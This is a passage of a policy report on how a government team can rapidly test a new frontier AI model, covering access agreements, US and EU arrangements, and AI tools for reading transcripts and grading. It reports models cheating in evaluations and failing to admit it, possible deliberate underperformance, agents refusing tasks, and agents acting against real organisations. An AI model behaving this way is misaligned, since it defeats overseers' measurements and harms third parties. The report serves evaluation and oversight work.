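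For a surge team, the choice depends mostly on how it has prepared. In advance, lawyers can settle the agreement, both sides can approve a general question-and-answer program, and staff can rehearse with a model that is already on sale. When the new model appears, the developer loads the new weights, and reviewers check only the code that has changed. An enclave test of a few hundred secret questions could then fit into the first days of an assessment.

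A government that has done none of this should probably use the API under a no-logging contract, because a first attempt at an enclave would take too long. It should hold back part of its question set, as MLCommons did, and assume that the developer may have seen the rest.

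## What access to a new model must be agreed in advance, and will the agreements hold?

Enclaves and no-logging contracts protect a test that the developer has already agreed to. The government and the developer must first settle which version of the model the testers get, what they may do with it and for how long. A government that waits until an emergency to negotiate these terms will be dealing with a company that may be days from releasing a product and has little reason to offer more than the minimum.

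### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. It sorts access to the model by how far inside it testers can look. With black-box access, testers send text and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and the ability to train it further. White-box access lets testers see everything that happens inside the model as it works.

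They turn this into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table shows where each kind of access falls.

| Access | What testers can find with it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API, after release | How the product treats a customer | Below AL1 |
| A version with safeguards reduced, and filters that testers can switch off | What the model knows, and how much the safeguards hide | AL1 |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability or from a refusal | AL1 |
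| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts don't bring out, and how easily someone could train the safeguards away | AL2 |
| Probabilities of each word | Precise estimates from few attempts | AL2 |
| Internal activity | Hidden behaviour, including signs of deliberate underperformance | AL3 |

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from customers. Seeing the reasoning can change how testers interpret a bad result. If a model gives a useless answer about a toxin, for example, its reasoning may include the right answer and a plan to withhold it. But the reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so testers should treat it only as a clue.

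With the word probabilities available at AL2, testers need to repeat questions far fewer times. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 attempts has a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each option can read the 30% from a single reply. This helps less with models that reason before answering, because the answer depends on the reasoning they produce in that attempt.

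A developer can give testers white-box access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings, without handing over the weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers and provide a special API, or invite the testers to its offices. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a private model. The evidence that it finds more comes from open-weight models, where researchers manipulated the model's internal activity and uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

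Technical information takes less effort to provide but is easy to forget. Suppose testers get a model to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's own team got 60% on similar ones. If the developer shares its result, the testers will know that their elicitation has failed; otherwise they may report the 20%. When METR tested an OpenAI model, the company confirmed only that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which was useful even though it revealed almost nothing. It also helps testers to have the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives the model), a list of topics the developer left out of the training data, and a description of the safeguards.

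How much testers can do with their access depends on how long they have it. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repair and rerun those that fail. Charnock and colleagues say that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one tested.

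More of one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, testers who have a few days and can see the model's word probabilities can get by with fewer attempts. But a government shouldn't accept extensive documentation in place of a good version of the model, because documents can't reveal a hidden behaviour that the developer doesn't know about.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

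Charnock and colleagues argue that better access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there. The second benefit gives developers their own reason to grant better access.

Suppose a government treats a model as dangerous if it completes a certain attack in at least half of its attempts. With 10 attempts, the government would wrongly flag a model whose true success rate is 40% about 37% of the time, and would miss a model whose true rate is 60% about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, those error rates fall to about 3% and 2%. A developer that limits testers to a handful of attempts therefore runs a serious risk of having its model wrongly called dangerous.

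Extra attempts only reduce the effect of chance. If the safeguards make the model refuse, a thousand attempts will give the same wrong result as ten. Access to a version with reduced safeguards therefore matters more than a generous quota, which is why Charnock and colleagues include it in their lowest level. The three levels are based on public information and conversations with experts, so they are one group's judgement of what is reasonable. The group suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when a decision about release depends on the results. It considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers now.

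By that standard, a surge team needs AL2 or better, because a big jump in ability is the reason for calling it in.

### The clauses of a ready agreement

An agreement that a team can use on the first day has to settle at least eight things. The terms in the table are suggestions.

| Clause | Workable term | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A list of events that oblige the company to call the government | The company decides alone whether a model is important enough |
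| Notice | A warning some weeks before access begins | Experts and computing aren't free when the model arrives |
| Model version | A near-final version, plus one with safeguards reduced, and notice of later changes | The team tests a model that nobody will use |
| Query limits | Enough for the largest planned test, with the price settled | The test runs into a customer's limit, or into an argument over the bill |
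| Logging | What the company keeps of the prompts and replies, and who may read it | Secret questions end up in the company's ordinary records |
| Confidentiality | Who in government may see the model and the results | Lawyers have to clear each new expert one at a time |
| Publication | The company may remove trade secrets but can't block a conclusion | A dispute delays the findings until after release |
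| Named contact | One person and a deputy on each side, reachable at any hour | Warnings go astray |

The query limit should be a number, such as the 1.4 million tokens a minute that the 10-billion-token test would need.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint a liaison to coordinate the evaluation, as firms in other industries do for outside assessors. A liaison would spare the company's engineers from answering the same request from several officials. The liaison's duties should include reporting incidents within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, to avoid another delay like AISI's in July.

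The trigger is the hardest clause to write. An illustrative version might read:

> The company will notify the institute within two working days if a model (a) scores higher on the agreed hacking or biology tests than any model the company has released, (b) is used by more than 100 of the company's staff, or (c) is planned for release within the next 60 days.

Condition (c) is the easiest to check and the easiest to avoid, because the company sets the date. Condition (b) covers a model the company keeps for its own use. Condition (a) matches the government's worry most closely, but it depends on the company running the tests promptly and reporting the results honestly. If the agreement had only one of these conditions, a company could comply with the wording and still surprise the government, so it needs all three.

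The clause on publishing findings matters less than the others in the first week, but publication causes more trouble afterwards. If the agreement doesn't cover it, officials who find something alarming will have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking the company's trust during the emergency.

### American agreements with developers

The American testing centre has agreements with at least five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these two agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover the other frontier developers.

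NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. By the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and praised CAISI's voluntary approach.

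NIST's announcement includes no notice period, minimum testing time or query limit, so outsiders can't tell how many of the eight clauses the agreements settle. According to the announcement, experts from across the government may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A surge team drawn from several agencies could probably use the centre's access, so each agency wouldn't have to negotiate its own.

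Many of those experts would come from the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. It was founded in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies. Members work together to develop tests, assess risks and run exercises in which they try to break models. Their work covers topics ranging from nuclear and chemical weapons to conventional military uses.

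TRAINS gives the government a standing list of specialists who have already worked together, and it is the closest US equivalent of the reserve corps that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Unlike that corps, it draws on people already in government, so it doesn't help bring in experts from companies or universities.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA. NIST, which hosts the testing centre, has only a consulting role. Section 3 sets out the following process:

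1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
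5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies had 60 days to set this up. The order also rules out using the section to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days of access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two versions. The order allows at most 30 days and sets no minimum. Even the full 30 days would barely cover the usual minimum in the EU's code for developers, which is 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. AISI's light and standard rounds together take two to four weeks, so its deepest round would not fit unless the team ran the rounds side by side.

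The access period also runs out whether or not the government is ready. In the calculation at the start, a team without testing software can't begin until day 60. If its access started on day 0, it would lose the model a month before it could begin. Being ready therefore matters more under a fixed period than under an open-ended agreement.

In step 2, the government can hardly judge whether a model passes a hacking benchmark without running the benchmark on it, so it needs some access before the model counts as covered. The order doesn't specify how long this testing takes or whether it uses up part of the 30 days.

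The order covers only hacking. A new model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at breaking into computers could fall below the threshold, and the government would then have to rely on the testing centre's agreements, which cover biology and chemistry. A surge team therefore needs both the order and the agreements to stay in effect.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was complete and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling"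 in Fortune's *Baffling* (2026).

Outsiders know of the contents mostly from people who attended. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that officials had not let attendees scan or photograph the text, so the companies were essentially working from memory. The table compares these accounts with the eight clauses.

| Clause | What was known by autumn 2026 |
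|---|---|
| Trigger | Closed models with state-of-the-art ability and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Notice | Companies were still unsure how to approach the government |
| Model version | As close to public release as possible |
| Query limits | No reported term |
| Logging | Detailed records of who uses the model |
| Confidentiality | Storage in high-security environments and limits on which employees have access |
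| Publication | No process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release |
| Named contact | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |

The security terms look the most complete, probably because the companies cared most about them. The terms that determine how fast testing could start are the weakest. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to trusting developers to "know what I mean".

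Secrecy also makes the framework harder to use. Companies that weren't at the meeting can't prepare for terms they haven't seen, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that these companies would not take part. Officials outside the small group that wrote the framework can't prepare either. An expert called in from a national laboratory might not know what a company had promised or whom to ask.

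The details were still secret in October. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA director's role in both helping to set the threshold and deciding which models pass it, with nobody outside to catch an error. It also called for public criteria for trusted partners. Four days later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed unsettled questions, including which models the framework covers and who may see it.

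The White House has meanwhile obtained a broader promise from six companies, including Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. After meeting the president, they signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which concerns independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 30 September). Audits could give a surge team useful records, but a promise to hire auditors doesn't oblige a company to let the government test a model.

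### Britain and the European Union

AISI also depends on cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that the institute wants to help developers establish good practice that could later become formal technical standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated by letting both AISI and its American counterpart test several versions of their safety filters, and by sharing filter scores and known weaknesses that a customer would never see.

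An unusual weakness of the British arrangement is that the most important developers are American. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the talks knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the White House framework, and Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question in October. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, it might have to wait up to 30 days while the US government had the model first. If the framework barred sharing, AISI could lose early access against the wishes of both the developer and the British government. Britain should settle this with Washington before an emergency.

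The EU instead has a legal power to demand access. Article 92 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate and to fine began on 2 August 2026.

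The Commission's power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act suits an investigation better than an emergency. The Commission may use it when the documents it has requested don't show whether a company is complying, or to investigate risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It must give reasons and set a deadline. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, so the Commission probably couldn't use the power to examine a model before then.

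Access before release comes from the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access and enough time, usually at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the Code's three standards: AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. The Code also doesn't require the evaluators to be government staff, so a European surge team couldn't rely on it for its own access to a model.

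### Where the agreements could fail

A developer may decline to sign an access agreement. Meta had not signed one by 24 June 2026, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models as OpenAI, Google and others had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The Congressional Research Service warned that the order leaves gaps if major developers stay out. Two months later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without a public list of participants, outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps are.

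Political disputes are a second risk, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best test so far. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and had tried to label it a supply chain risk. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced them off the public market. Yet Anthropic commented on the draft framework that summer, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, lists it among the companies at the 4 August meeting. Cooperation on testing evidently survived a severe dispute, although Anthropic may have felt that stopping would be too damaging.

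Cooperation can also break down on the government's side. Chris Fall, the testing centre's director, announced the May agreements. By mid-August, Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, had written to the Commerce Department citing public reports that the White House had abruptly removed both Fall and Collin Burns, another of the centre's leaders. The contracts presumably remained valid, but a company that called its usual contact in an emergency might have got no answer. Agreements should therefore name a post and a deputy as well as a person.

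A model that a company uses only internally may never reach the trigger. NIST describes its agreements as covering evaluation before models become publicly available, and the order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so without a planned release there is no date to count from. In August, officials also encouraged companies to submit models near release instead of early versions. This saves effort on versions that will change, but the incidents of July 2026 involved models acting outside their tests before release, and AISI wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The testing centre has assessed unreleased models, and developers may volunteer one at any stage, but only a trigger like condition (b) above would oblige a company to submit one.

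Open-weight models need no agreement once the developer has released them. The framework leaves them out, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it was never meant for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. But a surge team gets an open-weight model only when everyone else does, and nobody can recall the weights if the test results are alarming. Testing before release would therefore be more valuable for these models than for private ones. Mitchell reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That might bring in American developers, but it would give the government no leverage over foreign ones.

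### Voluntary access or a legal power

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change. The first American ones were made before any law required them. They remained in place after the president who oversaw them left office and his main AI order was repealed in January 2025, and NIST then rewrote them to suit the new administration. Congress would have needed far longer to pass an equivalent law and longer still to amend it.

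An even better reason for voluntary agreements is that they encourage candour. A developer that tells testers about its filters' known weaknesses, or explains why a prompt is failing, gives help that an inspector could not easily demand. If the same company faced a regulator that could fine it, lawyers would probably check each answer first, and the company would hand over only what the law required.

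Companies will be candid with testers only while they believe that testers won't use what they reveal against them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is highly critical of Trump, argues that the June export controls in effect turned the voluntary scheme into licensing. On 26 June, two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also described the framework to Semafor as de facto licensing. Neither critic shows that OpenAI had no choice. But a developer that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market has reason both to take part and to be careful about what it reveals.

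The argument for a legal power is that everyone would know which models it covered, how long testers would get and what would happen to a company that refused. Publicly fixed terms would also let developers challenge unfair demands in court. Voluntary practice has been least reliable on the length of access. Testers got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code of Practice.

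But a legal power can be slow, as Article 92 shows, and a company that objects can go to court while the emergency continues. The choice depends on whether a government thinks companies are more likely to cooperate but give too little time, or to refuse access altogether. In the United States in 2026, too little time was the more common problem. A refusal would do more damage, particularly if it came from the company with the dangerous model.

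A government could combine negotiated agreements with a legal requirement by passing a law that applies only where no agreement exists. Companies with agreements would keep their terms, and the rest would be subject to default terms set by the law, such as 14 days' notice and 20 business days of access at AL2. The Congressional Research Service lists compulsory testing before release among the options for Congress. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure and review by a judge. The default terms would need similar safeguards, or companies would suspect that officials might use the tests for other purposes.

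Such a law would give companies a reason to sign early and would set minimum terms for the agreements. It could compel a company to open an API, but it couldn't make the company's engineers good at helping outside testers get the best out of the model. Testers would still depend on the company's goodwill for that help, so the government would need to negotiate its agreements and practise using them while relations were good.

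## How far can AI tools stretch a small team?

Under the American executive order, a government team gets at most 30 days with a covered model, and the American testing centre had just over 20 staff in late 2025. AI models can now do part of each of six jobs in an assessment: writing test code, adapting tests to a new model, scoring answers, reading transcripts, looking for faults in the testing platform and drafting the report. The evidence is strongest for scoring answers and reading transcripts, where one model, which evaluators call a judge, assesses what another has written.

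### Writing and adapting tests

Any recent coding agent can write a simple Inspect task like the flag-finding example, but writing a useful test is harder. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that turns a software team's past code changes into tasks for other agents. The system accepts a set of tasks only if a clearly stronger model passes more of them than a weaker one. Otherwise, it repairs the set and tries again. Expert auditors rated the tasks 2.3 out of 3 and the pass/fail verdicts 2.6. The most common fault was leaving necessary information out of a task.

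The acceptance rule may produce tasks that reflect the quirks of two existing models, because the system adjusts the tasks until those models come out in the expected order. A surge team would be using the tasks on a third model. The yield is also modest. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which builds tasks from records of real coding work, kept 129 of 300 candidates after automated screening and some human review.

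Both projects test ordinary programming, where past work supplies the tasks. Weapons chemistry has no comparable public archive of past work. In November, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. For now, a surge team should probably use AI to write the supporting code for a test and let specialists choose the task.

Somebody also has to check the code. *TestJack* (2026) points out that a fixed test catches only the mistakes its writers thought of. For one popular coding benchmark, 93 professional developers had to screen the problems by hand. AI reviewers can help, but *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found in March that they raised only about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised, though newer models may do better.

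Adapting a test to a new model mostly means finding out why the model fails. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below its predecessor on a set of command-line tasks. Using its transcript tool, Docent, Transluce found the likely reason in less than an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one, and the prompt never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. Transluce chose a case that favors its own tool, but a surge team that missed the timeouts would have reported a decline in ability that probably hadn't happened.

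AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports several such faults in an early study of 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily on hard tasks. Two used a tool on fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every turn. Each fault needs a different remedy. The team might ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, change the prompt or rewrite the scaffolding, but it can't tell from the pass rate which to try.

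### Why somebody has to read the transcripts

Refusals make a score too low, and cheating makes it too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI tested for this tried to cheat in some attempts. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so a team can't predict how often a new model will cheat from its ability.

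Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading the transcript. The models in AISI's study didn't reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

CAISI had searched its old records for the same problem. In late 2025, its researchers Hamin and Edelman reported that cheating had produced at least 4.8% of the results in an internal hacking test, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two public benchmarks, the figure was 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating they listed. These figures are minimums and count only successful cheating.

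Even a fairly small amount of cheating can ruin a measurement if it happens on the hardest tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. An official who got only one of these numbers would have been badly misinformed.

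### Inspect Scout, step by step

Inspect Scout is a free tool that AISI and the company Meridian Labs built to search transcripts. It runs scanners, small programs that each take all or part of a transcript and return a result, such as "refused" or "did not refuse". Some scanners only match words, while others ask a judge model a question. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the ready-made scanners detect refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. The tool can also read transcripts from sources other than Inspect, including Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, so a surge team could use it on records that a developer hands over.

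*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its method on 40 hacking tasks that agents attempted ten times each. Its writers include staff from AISI, CAISI and METR.

1. Decide on the question. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made the results invalid.
2. Put the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some by hand. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers saw agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found some refusals and missed others.
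4. Narrow the question to something visible in the text, in this case whether the agent refused.
5. Write the scanner. The judge chose between four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.
6. Compare the judge's labels with a person's. On 400 samples they agreed 99% of the time. The comparison also exposed a gap, because some agents had simply declared the task unsolvable, so the researchers added that behaviour to the third label.
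7. Use the results, for example by running the refused tasks again with a different prompt.

A scanner can be very short. This illustrative one asks a yes-or-no question about each whole transcript:

```python
from inspect_scout import Scanner, Transcript, llm_scanner, scanner

@scanner(messages="all")
def left_scope() -> Scanner[Transcript]:
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Did the agent attack any machine except the named target?",
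        answer="boolean",
    )
```

The tester runs it with a command that names the folder of transcripts and, optionally, a file of human labels to check it against.

The first version of a scanner usually needs work. Some judges in the refusal study continued the hacking task instead of grading it, until the researchers told them plainly that they were reading someone else's transcript. Judges also tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text and sometimes report content that isn't there, so Dubois and colleagues recommend having them cite the relevant passages. A team that switches to a new judge has to validate the scanner again.

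The 99% figure is for detecting refusals, which are usually obvious enough that one researcher could label the examples alone. Cheating is harder to detect because it depends on what the task allowed. The review tool in CAISI (2025) therefore gives three different judge models the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat with examples of each, then averages their confidence scores. It also has an "other" category for cheating that isn't on the list.

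### How much reading is left

Suppose a team has 2,000 transcripts and 2% of them, or 40, contain a problem. The judge catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 3% of the other 1,960:

real problems flagged = 40 × 0.90 = 36
false alarms = 1,960 × 0.03 ≈ 59
transcripts for people to read = 36 + 59 = 95

At half an hour each, people can read the 95 items in about 48 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 2,000, but the judge misses 4 problems. One reviewer could finish the 95 in a little over a week, while all 2,000 would take about half a year.

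Problems may be much more common than 2%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests. At that rate, the same judge would flag about 305 transcripts, which would take 153 hours to read, and would miss 28 transcripts with problems. Only a sixth of the flagged transcripts would be false alarms, compared with well over half at the 2% rate, but there would be more to read.

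The half-hour figure assumes that the judge points to the suspicious passage. Many transcripts in AISI's 2025 study were as long as a novel, too long to read in full in that time.

The judge's 90% detection rate is the figure a team is least likely to know. Small spot checks are unlikely to reveal it. With 4 problems among 1,905 unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 100 has only about a one in five chance of including any of them. It is more practical to test the judge on transcripts with known problems, though if it finds 36 of 40, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

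Labelling 200 transcripts to collect known cases takes a team 100 hours, twice as long as reading everything that the judge flags. But the team can do that work in a quiet month and keep the labels for every later judge. METR has already done some of it in *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, of which people reviewed 2,690. METR had told the model to misbehave in some of the transcripts, which produces examples of rare behaviour. Most of the collection is public, so a government would also want a private set that developers can't train on.

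### Transect and very long runs

Scout works well when a team has many transcripts and a definite question. A single attempt can now run for days, though, and the question may be simply what happened. AISI released Transect in October 2026 for this purpose. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, explain that an analyst first writes a specification for a type of test, with the task's background and a fixed list of activities such as "debugging" or "writing up". The software then goes through five stages:

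1. Ingest: it numbers each output of the main agent, so that everything else can go on one timeline.
2. Select: the analyst picks the task and the attempt.
3. Scan: some scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use and messages from human operators, without calling a model. Others ask a judge to label each step.
4. Store: it puts the results in tables that the analyst can reuse to compare runs.
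5. Render: it draws an interactive report in which each label links to the passage behind it.

The researchers tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent and its 79 sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens. According to the timeline, the run began with a long stretch spent mostly on permissions and set-up. Writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens that the researchers could assign to an activity. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

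A reader of the finished paper couldn't have known any of this, but it is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Each output got only one main label, so the labels would miss hypotheses formed in passing. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the work. It labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82% of them, which shows consistency, but nobody collected human labels to check whether its labels were right.

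AISI's *Transect* (2026) tells reviewers to inspect both the passages behind a label and how the software produced it. For a surge team, the tool is mainly useful for showing an expert which pages to read first.

### Checking the judge's marks

AI judges are already good enough to mark routine answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND tool for stress-testing these judges. It cites recent studies in which a simple judge with a marking scheme did as well as more complicated methods, and cost far less than human graders without expert knowledge. The comparison doesn't cover expert graders, whom a team needs for weapons questions.

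AI judges tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers from models in their own family. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's method for measuring such biases during an evaluation. In its example, an invented researcher, Florence, marks 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has a judge mark the same answers with the same scheme.

The method fits one statistical model to all the marks. It assumes that behind each mark is a hidden score φ on a continuous scale, with cutpoints *c* that divide the scale into the ten marks:

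φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader
log-odds of a mark above j = φ − cⱼ

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, so the gap between them is 2β₁. Suppose the gap is −0.8 and Florence gives more than 6 to half of the answers. The judge's odds of doing so are then e^(−0.8), or about 0.45 to 1, so it gives more than 6 to only 31% of them. The method also gives a range for the gap. If the whole range is below zero, Florence has good evidence that the judge is stricter than she is, and she can change the judge's instructions or allow for the difference.

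More terms in the first formula answer more questions.

| Question | Term to add |
|---|---|
| Which of two models gives better answers? | The model that wrote the answer |
| Does the judge favour its own family? | The combination of grader and model |
| Is one of several judges unusually strict? | A separate effect for each judge |
| Do graders disagree more about some questions? | The combination of grader and question |
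| Does the judge reward length? | The number of tokens in the answer |

For a surge team, the second row matters most. A judge that favours its own model family exaggerates the improvement from an old model to a new one if only the new model belongs to that family. A judge that is equally strict with every model still ranks the two correctly, though it could put both on the wrong side of a fixed danger threshold. Florence's data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how biased current judges are. A team has to measure that on its own questions, using answers its own experts have marked.

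### Looking for faults in the testing platform

AISI also used AI to look for holes in its own defences. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of its research platform that held no real data. The models started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach other people's files and credentials. AISI compared three ways of using them:

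| Method | Effort to start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | Lowest | The most serious-sounding reports, many of them exaggerated or wrong |
| An agent attacks the platform on its own, as an Inspect test | Higher | A real and unexpected route to other users' data |
| A security researcher directs the model and approves each action | Highest | The same route |

The route took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000. The source-code review was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could tell real faults from false ones. A basic commercial alarm system noticed none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it.

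The exercise is cheap enough for any government with a testing platform to copy, and the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has described similar work in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. But the exercise finds only the kind of fault it is designed to find. AISI published its account on 7 July, less than three weeks before agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real organisations. Those agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed, so a search for misconfigurations would probably not have flagged it.

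### Drafting the report

The evidence on drafting is thinner. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI on the whole process of evaluating 20 different agents, from choosing criteria to writing code and producing a report. It compared the outputs in pairs on measures such as code quality and relevance, because no correct answer existed. This method can show which of two evaluations is better, but both might be wrong.

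Pilditch and colleagues searched three scholarly databases for the references in the Transect study's agent-written manuscript and couldn't confirm 18 of 46. For a human-written paper on the same problem, they couldn't confirm 4 of 69. A missing record doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but somebody would have to check each one.

An assessment for a minister should be easier to draft with AI tools because it needs few references and many numbers. A program can copy scores from the logs into a report that staff drafted before the test, and a model can then suggest the wording around them. If each claim links to a log or a transcript passage, a person can check the draft in hours.

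### Four risks and the replies to them

The usual way to catch a judge's mistakes is to add a second judge. If two judges each catch 90% of the problems and make their mistakes independently, and the team reads everything that either one flags, the expected number of missed problems falls from 4 to less than 1. People would read about 155 transcripts, which would take 78 hours. If both judges miss the same problems, the number missed stays at 4. The actual result will fall between these two cases, and closer to the second when the judges come from one model family. Using judges from different developers should help, though they will all have been trained on much the same text.

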